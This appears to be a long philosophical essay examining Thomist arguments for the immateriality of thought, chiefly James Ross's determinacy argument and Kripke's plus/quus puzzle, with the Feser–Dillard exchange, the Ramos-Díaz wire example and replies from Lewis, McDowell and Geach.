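Klima has a richer account of how people acquire concepts. He takes Aquinas to mean that people gather many experiences, over generations and with the help of language, until someone grasps what is essential to a kind of thing. A materialist can accept that people gather and compare experiences, and can add that this happens in brains. Klima would say that the final grasp of an essence is something more. He may be right, but the argument about place and time does not show it. The musical score raises the same difficulty, because it is both universal and made of ink. If its universality comes from the minds of musicians, Klima still has to show that no physical thing could have universality of its own.

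### Whether a body can know itself

Pasnau thinks little of the argument from self-knowledge that Aquinas gives in the commentary on the *Sentences*. He prefers an argument by the fifth-century Greek philosopher Proclus, which Aquinas quoted near the end of his life in the *Commentary on the Book of Causes* (English translation 1996). Medieval universities thought the *Book of Causes* completed Aristotle's metaphysics, but Aquinas was the first to recognize that its author had drawn it from Proclus.

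Proclus reasons that whatever turns toward something is in contact with it. If a body turned toward itself, each of its parts would have to be in contact with all the others, which is impossible because they lie in different places. If knowing oneself is a way of turning toward oneself, then no body can know itself, and a mind that knows itself is not a body.

Pasnau calls the argument from self-knowledge brilliant. As he reads it, self-knowledge requires the whole power of knowing to grasp the state of the whole power, and nothing spread out in space can do this. He thinks the most natural reply is to deny that even the intellect knows itself in this way. If opponents have no better reply, he considers the argument good.

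There seems to be a better reply. Proclus treats knowing as a kind of contact, but on the account that Klima and Pasnau share, it is a kind of encoding, and a code does not have to touch what it encodes. So a body could represent the whole of itself even though its parts lie in different places, just as a floor plan in a museum can show the whole building, including the wall on which it hangs.

Programmers have long written programs that print their own complete text. Such a program contains a description of its instructions and uses it twice, once to print the instructions and once to print the description itself, which avoids an endless series of descriptions inside descriptions. The program does not record every electrical state of the machine while it runs, but people do not know every state of their own minds either, since they forget things and misjudge their own motives. If self-knowledge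 has to be complete, it is doubtful that anyone has it. If it can be partial, nothing in its structure prevents a physical system from having it.

A materialist can say that a person knows themselves by means of a part of the brain. Someone could object that this part, like the floor plan in the museum, is not the whole, so the whole still does not grasp the whole. But we say that a person sees their own hand, although they use only their eyes and brain to do so. Pasnau himself explains Aquinas's view by saying that the whole human being thinks, using the intellect and the senses together.

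Medieval Aristotelians disagreed about whether a body could be aware of itself. According to Zupko, Buridan explained how animals perceive themselves by a subtle fluid that circulates through the body and transmits what the senses take in. He considered this awareness lower than the intellect's. His younger contemporary Nicole Oresme disagreed, and seems to have thought that animals are never aware that they see or hear.

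None of this shows that a program that prints its own text understands itself, since the printout may mean something only to the person who reads it. That objection applies equally to what a computer prints about eggs, so it does not depend on a special difficulty about self-knowledge. One could say instead that people are aware of their own thinking and that the program is aware of nothing. The argument would then be about consciousness, like Menuge's argument about endless loops, and would no longer depend on bodies having parts in different places. Klima's point against Pasnau, that an admirer of Proclus cannot suppose that material states represent everything material, also loses its force if bodies can represent themselves.

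## The argument from determinate meaning

Klima's argument from universal concepts depended on a claim about how matter records place. James Ross, who taught philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania, gave an argument in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992) that needs no theory of the senses. Feser, following a critic of the argument, Peter Dillard, puts it in three lines:

1. All formal thinking is determinate.
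2. No physical process is determinate.
3. So no formal thinking is a physical process.

Formal thinking is the kind people do in logic and mathematics, such as adding two numbers. It is determinate, in Ross's sense, if it has one exact form and no incompatible form fits it equally well. Ross allows that thinking may always need a physical medium, such as speech, but denies that it could be wholly physical.

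Thomists still discuss the argument. Ramos-Díaz (2024), in *From Indeterminacy to Immateriality*, calls it the Kripke-Ross argument, because premise 2 relies on the philosopher Saul Kripke's puzzle about addition.

### Why Ross starts with logic and arithmetic

The argument "If it rained, the match is off. It rained. So the match is off" has a form that logicians call *modus ponens*, which never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Ross holds that this guarantee belongs to each piece of reasoning, so someone who reasons this way about one football match has done something that would have preserved truth with any other premises. If the reasoning also fitted a second form, which gives the same result for football matches but leads from truth to falsehood elsewhere, it would not be valid, even though its conclusion happened to be true.

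Ross thinks the same of adding. A person who adds 11 and 11 is doing something that would have given 44 if the numbers had been 22 and 22. Nobody can add numbers that take longer than a lifetime to read, but Ross regards this limit as incidental, like being unable to do *modus ponens* in Portuguese. Someone who makes a mistake while adding is still adding, and someone who guesses the right answer is not, so adding cannot consist in producing a certain list of answers. Ross imagines a device that fetches each answer in a sealed envelope and hands it over unopened. The device would not be adding, even if it gave all the same answers as addition.

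These examples suit Ross because the definition of addition gives an exact answer in every case. This is harder to claim for a concept such as *bald*, which has no sharp boundary. At the end of the paper, Ross nevertheless extends premise 1 to all thinking, including the judgment that Greeks are courageous, and admits that this is harder to make convincing. Thomists need the extension for their conclusion about machines. The argument from formal thinking shows at most that a machine cannot do logic or arithmetic in the strict sense, so the machine might still understand the word "egg".

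### Plus and quus

Kripke's puzzle comes from a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which he presents it as Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him. He invents a function called "quus":

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

So plus and quus both give 22 for 12 and 10, and 112 for 56 and 56. But 68 plus 57 is 125, while 68 quus 57 is 5.

Suppose a person has never added a number as large as 57. Even if they had correctly added all 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, their answers would fit both addition and quus. When asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic objects that the person has always meant quus by "plus", and so should answer 5 to keep using the word in the same way.

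The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, but disputes what the person meant by "plus". The example does not depend on the number 57, since for everyone there are numbers larger than any they have added.

The person might remember thinking "I mean plus, not quus", but the sceptic can ask what those words meant. The person might also cite a more basic rule for adding. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the rule is to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. The sceptic then asks whether "count" meant counting or "quounting", which is the same as counting unless two heaps have been joined and one of them held 57 or more marbles. Any further rule would contain words that raise the same question.

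A more promising answer is that the person was disposed to say 125 if asked. One of Kripke's replies is that people's dispositions are finite, because their lives and brains are limited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic can therefore redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for numbers too large for the person to have any disposition to add. One could ask what the person would say with a much bigger brain and a much longer life, but nobody knows, and such a person might go mad.

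People are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose someone regularly answers 10 to "6 + 5" and 11 to "6 + 6". We would say this person adds badly. But if dispositions settled what people meant, the person would be computing some other function correctly. Kripke's main objection is that a disposition determines only what someone *will* say, while the meaning of "plus" determines what they *ought* to say.

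The sceptic claims that no fact about the person's past behaviour or state of mind determines that they meant plus. The puzzle does not depend on poor memory or lack of evidence, since the sceptic allows the person to know all of these facts. If the sceptic is right, there is no fact about what the person meant. The same problem arises for other words, because their meanings also cover endless cases. Boghossian (1989) gives the example of "horse", which applies to any horses on Alpha Centauri.

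Kripke calls it self-defeating to conclude that nobody means anything by any word. On Wittgenstein's behalf, he proposes that we can properly say someone means addition by "plus" if their answers agree often enough with other people's. He offers no fact about the individual that would answer the sceptic.

### What Ross takes from Quine, Goodman and Kripke

Ross combines Kripke's puzzle with two earlier ones. W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but if the linguist adjusts the translation of other words to fit, it might mean "undetached rabbit part" or "temporal stage of a rabbit". Quine argued that nothing in the speaker's behaviour decides between these translations. Nelson Goodman invented the colour word "grue" for things that are green until some future date and blue afterwards.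 Until that date, any evidence that an emerald is green is equally good evidence that it is grue.

Ross concludes that at least two incompatible functions fit any physical process, because they may differ only in cases that never occur. His example is a function that gives the ordinary sum for the first 10⁴⁰ years, which is longer than the universe is expected to last, and the sum plus one after that. Similarly, many different curves pass through any finite set of points on a graph. Even infinitely many answers would not be enough to identify the function, since a machine that had added every pair of even numbers could still differ from addition on the odd ones. A machine could never give all the answers needed to rule out the other functions, because it cannot do everything it does and also everything it might have done instead.

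Ross accepts that this applies to nature too, so that a falling stone fits some rival law as well as it fits the law of falling bodies. He does not deny that a benzene ring has a real structure. But a description of benzene includes the kinds of atoms in it, while addition has to be the same in a machine with gears as in one with electronic circuits.

The three puzzles do not support premise 2 equally well. Goodman's puzzle, which is about prediction, shows only that evidence can fail to tell us which of two things is true. An emerald can be definitely green even though our evidence so far also fits "grue". Premise 2 is the stronger claim that there is no fact to find. Quine does draw that conclusion, but he assumes that only behaviour could settle what a speaker means. Feser considers Kripke's puzzle the most important for Ross because Kripke's sceptic allows appeal to facts of every kind.

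Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about whether a machine is adding, whereas Ross concludes that it is not adding, because to add is to perform that function and no incompatible one. He compares the machine's adding to a puppet's walking, and to a flight simulator, in which pilots train but never fly. Ross argues that people do add, and so cannot be merely physical objects.

### The calculator

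A calculator shows 125 when someone enters 68 + 57. It will give only a finite number of answers in its working life. All of them fit addition, but they also fit a function that agrees with addition for every sum anyone will ever enter and gives 5 for the rest.

One might appeal instead to what the calculator would do with other sums. If someone enters 99,999,999 + 1, a typical model shows an error message, though the sum is 100,000,000. The calculator's dispositions therefore fit addition less well than they fit a function that gives the sum up to eight digits and an error message beyond that. The calculator is also disposed to fail when its battery runs down or someone leaves it on a hot stove. We naturally say that it adds, within limits, when it works properly, but this already assumes that it is supposed to add.

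Kripke made this point about malfunction in a 1984 lecture in Austria. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) explains the lecture from a transcript. Functionalists hold that mental states are like the states of a computer program, which can run on different hardware. For example, an old adding machine carries a one by turning a gear, while an electronic machine does it with a pulse.

Kripke first considers machines with a fixed amount of memory. Such a machine could in principle add numbers of any length if it received their digits one at a time from the right, because it would only have to store whether to carry a one. But it could not multiply numbers of every length. More importantly, every real machine eventually breaks down, so none gives the right answer in every case.

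Burgess illustrates this with "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers if they are below some very large number N, and zero otherwise. He suggests making N greater than the number of particles in the visible universe. This bound is too small, since computers routinely multiply numbers with hundreds of digits. But the example works if N has more *digits* than there are particles, because no machine could then reach a case where multiplication and nultiplication differ.

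A functionalist may reply that the machine would always give the product if it did not malfunction. However, a machine malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and we cannot learn from physics what anything is supposed to do. If a machine answers 5 to "68 + 57", this is a fault if it is meant to add, but correct if it is meant to "quadd", in which case 125 would be the fault. Burgess explains that physical facts may settle whether a machine is malfunctioning *as an implementation of a particular program*, but not which program to judge it by.

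An engineer who opened the calculator would find no part that checks whether a number is below 57, which seems a good reason to reject quus as a description of this machine. Ross would answer that however finely we describe the mechanism, some other rival function will fit it. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, adds that even a machine with a stuck gear could be working correctly, relative to an eccentric enough program. Stabler, in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that the standard account of physical computation escapes Kripke's criticism, and Dillard objects that the logic gates in a circuit have definite functions.

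### Asking the designer

In practice nobody worries that calculators might be quadding, because we know engineers built them to add. Kripke therefore asks us to imagine a machine that nobody designed and that fell from the sky. It would have the same physical properties as a calculator, but we could not appeal to anyone's intention to say which of its answers were faults.

If only the designer's intention makes the calculator an adding machine, then its meaning is derived. Its states stand for numbers and sums because a person takes them to. A materialist who gives this answer still has to explain the meaning in the designer's mind. If the intention is just a physical state of the designer's brain, the sceptic can ask whether it was an intention to build an adding machine or a quadding machine. Appealing to another designer raises the same question. So nothing means addition unless some mind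 can mean it without deriving that meaning from something else.

Feser reports the philosopher Jeff Buechner's reply to the suggestion that natural selection, rather than a designer, determines which program the human brain runs. For any program that selection might have given us, there is another with the same survival value. Ancestors who quadded rather than added, with a large enough number in place of 57, would have had just as many children.

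Feser also rejects the idea that God is the brain's programmer. On that view, the meaning of our thoughts would be in God's mind and not in ours, just as the meaning of a printed sentence is in its readers and not in the ink.

Another possibility is that nature contains purposes, so that part of the brain is *for* adding in the way Aristotle thought an acorn is for becoming an oak. Feser takes this seriously and remarks that a materialist could not accept it without giving up the modern idea of matter. But it would also be a problem for Ross, because if a natural purpose could make a process in the brain addition rather than quaddition, that process would be both physical and determinate, and premise 2 would be false. A Thomist who believes in natural purposes therefore has to hold that they are never exact enough to do this.

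### Whether people only simulate addition

Some philosophers accept premise 2 and reject premise 1. They can say that people do not really add either, but only approximate it, as a door approximates a perfect rectangle. Feser says that Bernard Williams and Daniel Dennett in effect deny that any thought has determinate content. Ross calls the cost of this reply "astronomical", and Feser finds four objections to the reply in Ross's discussion.

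The simplest objection to this reply is that it implies nobody has ever added two numbers, which is wildly implausible. The reply also conflicts with the existence of mathematics and logic as bodies of knowledge. The natural sciences depend on both, so it is a strange position to adopt in the name of science. A determined opponent could still accept these consequences and say that approximate adding is good enough for engineers and physicists.

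Feser's third objection is that if nobody reasons by a valid form, no argument is valid, including the arguments for indeterminacy. He concludes that nobody could then be justified in believing anything, which may go too far. If people's reasoning agreed with *modus ponens* in every case they met, it would never lead them from truth to falsehood. They would lose the guarantee that it *could* not do so, which is what Ross means by validity, but they might still have good reason to trust it.

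The last objection is the strongest. Anyone who denies that people really add has to know what adding would be, and knowing this is already having an exact thought. Ross points out that defining a function takes as much exactness as performing one. Kripke's puzzle also depends on exact thought, since nobody could understand it without grasping the difference between plus and quus. Kripke himself says that "plus", given its usual meaning, denotes a completely precise function.

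This is a good defence of premise 1, but it does not support premise 2. A materialist can agree that people really add, and conclude from this that some physical processes must be determinate.

### Feser's defence of Ross

Feser's 2013 paper fills in parts of the argument that Ross left brief, including a reply to the content fallacy charge that Pasnau brought against Aquinas. Ross can seem to reason that because addition and *modus ponens* are abstract, thoughts about them must be immaterial. Feser answers that determinacy belongs to the thinking as well as to its object. Ross's examples support this. Someone who infers that the match is off is thinking about a match and the weather, not about *modus ponens*, but the reasoning itself has that form. The answer works less well when Ross extends the argument to all thinking. If the judgment that Greeks are courageous is exact, it is exact because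 of what it is about, which leaves open whether something physical could have exact content.

A more serious difficulty is that Kripke's sceptical argument applies to minds as much as to machines. If no fact of any kind makes it true that someone means plus, then an immaterial intellect would no more mean plus than a calculator does.

Feser begins his answer with the Thomist distinction between concepts and mental images. A mental image of the word "law" does not resemble law and could have stood for something else. Even if thinking of a circle produced a circular pattern of activity in the brain, the pattern would not be perfectly round, and could equally well be an oval or a figure with a thousand sides. So Feser can agree with Kripke that no inner picture settles what a person means.

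He also rejects the theory that a brain state means *triangle* because triangles cause it. Every figure with three straight sides has three angles, and vice versa, so the same figures would cause a state that meant *three-sided*. But the two concepts are different, as the philosopher John Haldane had pointed out, and it takes some geometry to show that they always apply to the same figures.

This still leaves the question of what makes a person mean plus. Feser holds that meaning something is a basic fact, which we cannot explain in terms of behaviour, images or dispositions. Kripke thought this answer might be impossible to refute, but called it "desperate" because it leaves it a mystery how a finite state of a finite mind could cover endless cases.

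Feser replies that Kripke imagines a mental state with a meaning attached to it, so that the same state could have had another meaning. Feser thinks concepts are not like this, and uses a distinction from John of St. Thomas, a seventeenth-century Thomist. Smoke is a sign of fire and a striped pole is a sign of a barber's shop, but both are "material signs", which are also things in their own right. A concept is a "formal sign", which has no nature apart from what it signifies. On this view, it makes no sense to suppose that the concept of addition might have been about quaddition.

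There is also an argument that formal signs must exist. We explain one word with others, as a dictionary does. If every sign needed another to give it meaning, the explanation would never end, so some signs must need no interpretation.

This argument shows that interpretation has to stop somewhere, but not that it stops at a sign with no nature of its own. Feser's view is also hard to combine with Klima's. For Klima, a concept is a real feature of the intellect that encodes its object. Such a feature has a nature of its own, so Kripke's sceptic could ask why it encodes plus and not quus, and answering that the feature is immaterial would not help.

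Feser's main reason for his view is that the alternatives fail. He argues that some thoughts have exact meanings and that no physical fact could give them those meanings. He does not explain how an immaterial state does so, but he thinks a mystery is far better than a self-defeating position. *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought* (Feser, 2017) returns to the same three-line argument to consider further objections from Dillard.

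## Whether thought is determinate and physical processes are not

Ross's argument requires that formal thinking is determinate and that no physical process is. In "Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism" (2011), Dillard raised two objections and concluded that Ross had not shown that thinking is immaterial. Feser replied in 2013, Dillard answered in "Ross Revisited" (2014), and Feser replied again in 2017. Much of their disagreement is about what the quus example proves.

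### Not knowing and there being no fact

Ross calls something indeterminate when there is no fact about it. This differs from underdetermination, where there is a fact but the evidence is not enough to establish it. If a coin lies under a cup, one side is up even though nobody can tell which, so the answer is only underdetermined. But there is no fact about whether Hamlet was born on a Tuesday, because Shakespeare never said and nothing else could settle it.

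Dillard's 2011 paper, as Feser reports it, argues that Ross has shown only underdetermination. We may be unable to tell from the physical evidence whether a person is adding or quadding, but the person may still definitely be adding, and the adding may be a physical process. Feser replies that Kripke and Ross both explicitly claim more than this. Kripke claims that even an all-knowing God could not find a fact that made the person mean plus rather than quus, and Ross says the indeterminacy of a machine is physical and logical, not just a limit on our knowledge. Feser compares them to a geometry teacher who says that no material thing is a perfect circle, and who does not mean that we just haven't found one yet.

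This shows what Kripke and Ross intended, but not that Ross's argument succeeds. Feser admits that Ross does not always make clear how underdetermination leads to indeterminacy. A machine's outputs always fit some rival function as well as they fit addition, so they do not settle which one it computes. To conclude that nothing settles it, Ross must also rule out everything else about the machine, including what it would have done with other numbers. He points out that no machine can give every answer it might have given. But a machine may still be disposed to give those answers, just as a wine glass can be fragile without breaking in every possible way or even being dropped.

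In 2014 Dillard added an example from biology, which Feser quotes. In mitosis, a cell divides and each new nucleus gets a copy of the chromosomes. Dillard defines "schmitosis" as a process that goes exactly like mitosis for an enormous number of divisions and then produces entirely different chromosomes. Every division that any cell ever undergoes fits both descriptions. Dillard thinks a cell can still be undergoing mitosis and not schmitosis, and that mitosis is physical even if this fact does not reduce to facts about the cell's smallest parts. Thinking might be physical in the same way.

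Feser accepts what Dillard says about the cell, at least for the sake of argument. Aristotelians already believe that material things have features that do not reduce to those of their parts. A dog, for example, is entirely material but can do things that no collection of its parts could do. But Feser thinks the cell example misses Ross's point, because Ross argues from the exact meaning of thoughts, and mitosis has no meaning.

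This reply concedes more than Feser suggests. If a cell can definitely be undergoing mitosis even though everything it does also fits schmitosis, then a rival description that fits a physical process does not by itself make the process indeterminate. So the quus example alone does not establish premise 2. Feser needs a further reason to think that physical things can have an exact nature but not an exact meaning.

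The reply also fits Ross's paper poorly. Ross's main argument is about the form of thinking, such as whether someone is adding or doing something else, and he argues separately for the exactness of content in the last footnote. He also says that once we describe the structure of a cell or an enzyme without its matter, the cell or enzyme fits some incompatible structure equally well. Ross could therefore treat mitosis as he treats benzene, since the description of mitosis mentions chromosomes, whereas addition involves no particular kind of matter.

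However, a physical thing can have a determinate property that doesn't depend on what it is made of. A wooden stool and a steel stool can both have exactly three legs. Addition is a harder case because it covers infinitely many sums, so we have to ask whether anything about a physical device could determine the answer to all of them.

### What a device would do

The most recent defence of Ross's line of argument uses a device simpler than a calculator. Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, takes it from Edward Stabler, who had meant it to refute Kripke. It is a wire. If someone sends three voltage pulses in at one end, three come out at the other. Stabler said that the wire computes the identity function, which gives back whatever number it receives. Now suppose that this wire can carry at most ten pulses, and that nothing comes out if someone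 sends in more. It then also fits a function that Ramos-Díaz calls "quidentity":

- quidentity of n = n, if n is 10 or less
- quidentity of n = 0, otherwise

(Ramos-Díaz's own definition already gives 0 for an input of exactly 10, which does not quite fit a wire that carries ten pulses.)

Ramos-Díaz imagines taking the wire to a planet where people learn quidentity at school and find identity strange. They would call the wire an excellent quidentity device, while we would call it a very limited identity device. The wire is physically the same on both planets, and Ramos-Díaz finds nothing in it that makes either description the correct one.

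Stabler answered that a system computes a function if physical laws guarantee that it would give the right outputs as long as it kept working normally for long enough. Ramos-Díaz follows Jeff Buechner in calling this circular, because what counts as working normally depends on which function the system is supposed to compute.

Someone could object that the wire follows one rule or the other and we cannot tell which, as Dillard says about thinking. Ramos-Díaz replies that there are endlessly many rival rules, and that the objector has identified no physical fact that would make one of them the right one. The wire cannot follow both rules either, since it would then have to give eleven pulses and also none. Ramos-Díaz concludes that the wire's physical properties alone do not make it follow any rule.

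Ramos-Díaz is right that nothing in the physics of a wire makes silence a mistake. But the wire's behavior is still definite, since it would carry ten pulses but not eleven. Quidentity fits this behavior, and identity does not fit the case of eleven pulses. So a materialist can say that the wire computes quidentity, and that "limited identity device" only expresses what we wanted from it.

Ramos-Díaz can then introduce another rival, which agrees with quidentity except for sequences of pulses too long for anyone to send before the end of the universe. He points out that the argument strictly requires only a function with a case that no physical system could reach, and that such a function need not be infinite. The argument therefore does not apply to a function small enough for a device to complete.

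Dillard objected to Ross in 2011 that there is a definite difference between an and-gate and an or-gate, the small circuits from which engineers build computers. An and-gate has two inputs and gives a high voltage only when both are high. The inputs have only four combinations, and a computer can go through them all in far less than a second. One of Ross's examples of exact thinking is conjunction. His version joins any number of statements, but the "and" that joins two statements is fully defined by four cases.

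Feser replies with Kripke's point about malfunction, that the circuit might be a broken gate of some other kind. Another reply does not depend on malfunction. Engineers usually let high voltage stand for "true". If they let it stand for "false", the same circuit computes "or" instead of "and", since its output is then false only when both inputs are false. The circuit's behaviour is exact, but it does not determine which logical function the circuit computes.

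This is a better argument for the Thomist than quus because it does not depend on cases that never occur. But it raises a different problem, which is what the voltages stand for. A materialist may look for the answer outside the circuit. Brian Leftow suggests, tentatively, that a brain together with its physical surroundings could settle what a thought is about even if the brain alone could not. Feser answers that Quine's linguist could see the surroundings too and still could not decide between "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part". He adds that we can think of the whole universe as one large machine and ask again which of its outputs are malfunctions. The reply from Quine is weak, since Quine counted only what people do and say as evidence. The reply about malfunction is stronger, because identifying a malfunction still requires a standard of correctness, and making the machine larger does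 not by itself supply one.

David Lewis offered another proposal, based on the idea that some properties are more natural than others because they mark real similarities between things. Green things resemble one another, but grue things examined before the crucial date do not resemble those examined after it. Lewis thought that when two interpretations fit a person's dispositions equally well, the person means the more natural one, which would favour plus over quus. Naturalness only decides between interpretations that fit equally well. The hour hand of a clock goes from 11 to 2 in three hours, so it follows clock arithmetic even though ordinary addition is simpler.

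The usual reply is that simplicity helps us guess which of two hypotheses is true, but doesn't help if there is no fact of the matter. But Lewis thinks naturalness is part of what *makes* it a fact that someone means plus. This may not explain why a person ought to answer 125. Thomists can't easily object that no property is more natural than another, because they believe that things have real natures.

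### Matter that has purposes

Dillard also based an objection on Ross's own Aristotelianism. Aristotelians believe that material things have powers directed at particular effects, as a match is directed at producing flame. The production of flame by a match seems to be a determinate physical process. If nature contains such powers, it is odd to say that everything physical is indeterminate.

Feser answers that forms in matter are always individual and imperfect, and are universal only when an intellect abstracts them. The powers of a material thing therefore only approximate the exact functions we use to describe them. He supports this with Ross's later book *Thought and World* (2008), which describes the equations of physics as idealizations that nature approximates.

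In the 1992 paper, however, Ross says that this is not the kind of indeterminacy he has in mind, because the rival functions are idealizations too. Something can also be imperfect without being indefinite. A hand-drawn circle, for example, isn't a perfect circle, but its shape is definite. Ross says in the last footnote that physical reality is infinitely more definite than any contingent truth we can state about it. The approximation that Feser describes is therefore no reason to deny that there is a fact about what a physical thing is doing.

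Feser's second answer uses an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose a structure in dogs' brains evolved because it helped them get meat. A dog will be just as satisfied and well fed by vegetable protein that looks, smells and tastes like meat. So we have no reason to say that the structure represents meat rather than anything edible with that smell and taste. As Putnam puts it, evolution made dogs' ideas successful or unsuccessful, rather than true or false. Feser adds that a thing, like an ambiguous word, can be directed at something without being directed at anything exact.

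Putnam's example works well against the view that survival value can give a brain state an exact meaning. But Thomists do not think that natural purposes consist in survival value, so it does not show that natural purposes are inexact. Some seem fairly exact, since on the Aristotelian view an acorn that grew into a beech would have gone wrong.

Kripke and Ramos-Díaz could find nothing in a machine that sets a standard for when it has gone wrong. Ross's argument is therefore a serious problem for a materialist who believes only in particles and laws. But a Thomist, who believes in natural purposes, still has to explain why no part of the brain could have adding as its purpose.

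Thomists explain this by saying that adding involves universal concepts, which no organ can have. But that is the argument from universals, and Ross offered the argument from determinacy as independent support that modern philosophers could accept. Feser thinks the argument from qualia works only against the modern conception of matter, and the same may be true of Ross's argument. It shows that matter without purposes could not add, but Thomists do not believe that matter lacks purposes.

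### What makes an immaterial mind mean plus

Kripke's sceptic asked for any fact, mental or physical, that makes it true that someone means addition by "plus". Feser answered that meaning addition is a basic state with no nature apart from its meaning. We have to look at how he defends this claim to judge whether it answers the sceptic or only asserts that there is an answer.

Following Thomas Nagel, Feser holds that Kripke has in effect refuted the assumption that meaning has to consist in something else, such as behaviour, images or dispositions. Feser argues that we should give up this assumption because it leads to the absurd result that nobody means anything. G. W. Fitch objects that a basic state of meaning is just a "brute fact", and Arif Ahmed objects that Kripke's arguments against mental images would also count against such a state. Feser replies that both are imagining a state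 that could have had a different content, and he denies that a basic state of meaning could.

That position seems coherent. Explanations have to end somewhere, and they could end at meaning. But calling the state immaterial doesn't help answer the sceptic. The answer relies on the claim that the state cannot exist without its meaning, and a materialist could make the same claim about a state of a living human being. Such a materialist would say that meaning "plus" depends on the brain without reducing to what the neurons do, just as Feser allows that a dog's powers depend on its parts without reducing to them.

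Feser would answer that any brain state has a chemistry and a shape, and so has a nature apart from its meaning. A pattern of firing neurons might therefore have meant something else. This is his best reason for thinking that a basic state of meaning must be immaterial. But a materialist who says that thinking does not reduce to neurons does not identify the thought with the pattern. To rule out this view, Feser has to show that a feature of a material being can never have its meaning essentially, and the quus example does not show that.

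Calling thought immaterial does not explain how it comes to be exact. The argument for immateriality works by elimination: we have exact thoughts, nothing physical could make them exact, so something else does. This is a respectable form of argument, but it depends on the list of physical candidates being complete. The list includes behaviour, images, causes and dispositions, but omits irreducible features of living things and natural purposes, both of which Aristotelians accept.

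Ramos-Díaz draws a more cautious conclusion, that physical properties *alone* cannot make anything follow a rule. He leaves open whether something physical could follow one through additional, non-physical capacities. He also holds that the regress of designers and interpreters must end with the human mind. Both a Thomist and a property dualist, who thinks that the brain is the only thing that thinks but has some properties that physics does not describe, can accept that conclusion.

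In his 2014 paper, Dillard also asks how we could know what anyone else is thinking if thoughts are immaterial, since we observe only their bodies. Feser replies that this is the old problem of other minds, which everyone faces. Dillard faces it too if he thinks that thoughts are physical but that we cannot infer them from the physical facts. Dillard also asks how a person could know that they were adding yesterday, when yesterday's behaviour fits quadding just as well. Feser answers that the person can remember the thinking as well as the behaviour. Both replies seem right, because whether there is a fact about what people mean does not depend on how easily anyone can find it out. Dillard himself insisted on the same point about the physical facts.

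### Doing without facts about meaning

A critic who accepts premise 2 can still reject premise 1, that formal thinking is determinate. Dillard suggested that Kripke's communal solution makes this possible. Kripke calls the solution "sceptical" because anyone who adopts it accepts that the sceptic is right and tries to show that we can live with the result.

On this view, no fact about Maria makes it true that she means addition by "plus", but other people may properly say that she does under certain conditions. Her teacher may say so once her answers agree with the teacher's often enough, and a shopkeeper may then trust her with the till. If she starts answering 5 to sums like 68 + 57, and keeps doing so after people correct her, they stop saying it. Saying that she means addition only makes sense in a community, because if Maria lived entirely alone, whatever seemed right to her would be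 right, and following a rule would be no different from thinking she was following it.

Dillard also mentions Quine's related idea that we can treat someone as meaning what we mean as long as their words do not cause "bizarreness reactions" in us, such as blank stares or rolled eyes.

Feser objects that such reactions are a poor guide to logic. Beginning students find the argument "Either 2 + 2 = 5 or the sky is blue; 2 + 2 is not 5; therefore the sky is blue" bizarre, but it is valid. Many people will accept the argument "If it is raining, the streets are wet; the streets are wet; therefore it is raining," which is invalid and would still be invalid if every logician accepted it.

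These examples count less against Kripke than against Quine. Kripke's solution is about when we may say that someone means something by a word, not about which arguments are valid. It also relies on a practice of teaching and correction, in which puzzled students eventually understand.

Feser's other, more serious objection is that a nod or a stare also needs a meaning, and the sceptic can ask what makes it a sign of agreement. Feser credits John Searle with the same point about the word "agreement", since nothing in the solution rules out its meaning "quagreement". A defender of Kripke can reply that people simply go on in similar ways, and that nobody has to interpret this first. But this reply requires it to be a fact that they do, and the sceptic had questioned whether there are facts of that sort.

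Dillard's 2014 paper tries to limit the damage of denying that thought is determinate. He argues that the logical validity of a sentence in a formal language has nothing to do with facts about human thinking, just as photosynthesis in the ferns of the Smoky Mountains has nothing to do with Tasmanian devils. Feser does not dispute that logic could be independent of us in this way, but he questions whether anyone could use it. On Dillard's proposal, *modus ponens* is valid, but there is no fact about whether anyone has ever reasoned by *modus ponens* rather than by some invalid form that has looked the same so far.

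Feser and Ross think that this position refutes itself, and Ramos-Díaz agrees. He points out that anyone who uses indeterminacy to argue that there are no logical rules is relying on a logical rule. This charge may be harder to prove than it looks. *Does the indeterminacy of reference rest on a mistake?* defends a related view, that there is no fact about which things our words refer to, so that "London" could equally well refer to a dormant volcano in Africa. Critics say that nobody could state this view if it were true. The paper replies that they misdescribe the view, for instance by assuming that it depends on some words having a definite reference.

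That reply helps Dillard only in part. If "London" refers to a volcano, the sentence "If London is wet, the roads are wet" still has the form "if p, then q". Ross's premise is about the form of reasoning, and someone can doubt what words refer to without doubting the form. Even if denying premise 1 is not strictly self-refuting, anyone who denies it must believe that nobody has ever determinately added two numbers. Premise 1 is much more plausible than any theory that would require giving it up, and more plausible than premise 2.

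John McDowell offers a way to accept that thought is determinate without calling it immaterial. He thinks Kripke's sceptic wrongly assumes that understanding a word always involves interpreting it. A person who has learned the practice of adding simply understands "plus", and needs no inner sign or rule to determine its meaning. McDowell agrees with Feser that interpretation has to end in an understanding that needs no interpreting, but he locates that understanding in the customs people learn from one another. The sceptic can ask what makes this the custom of adding and not of quadding. McDowell rejects the question, much as Feser rejects it about concepts. If Feser can reject it for an immaterial intellect, it is hard to see why McDowell cannot reject it for a human being who has learned arithmetic.

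### Geach's argument from time

In his essay "What Do We Think With?", the British philosopher Peter Geach gave a different argument that thinking is not physical. He held that thinking is a basic activity, and that we cannot time it by a clock as we can basic bodily activities. A person may take four seconds to say "the match is off because it rained", but it seems wrong to say that the thought of the match took up the first second and the thought of the rain the last. If every basic physical activity has a position in physical time and thinking does not, then thinking is not physical.

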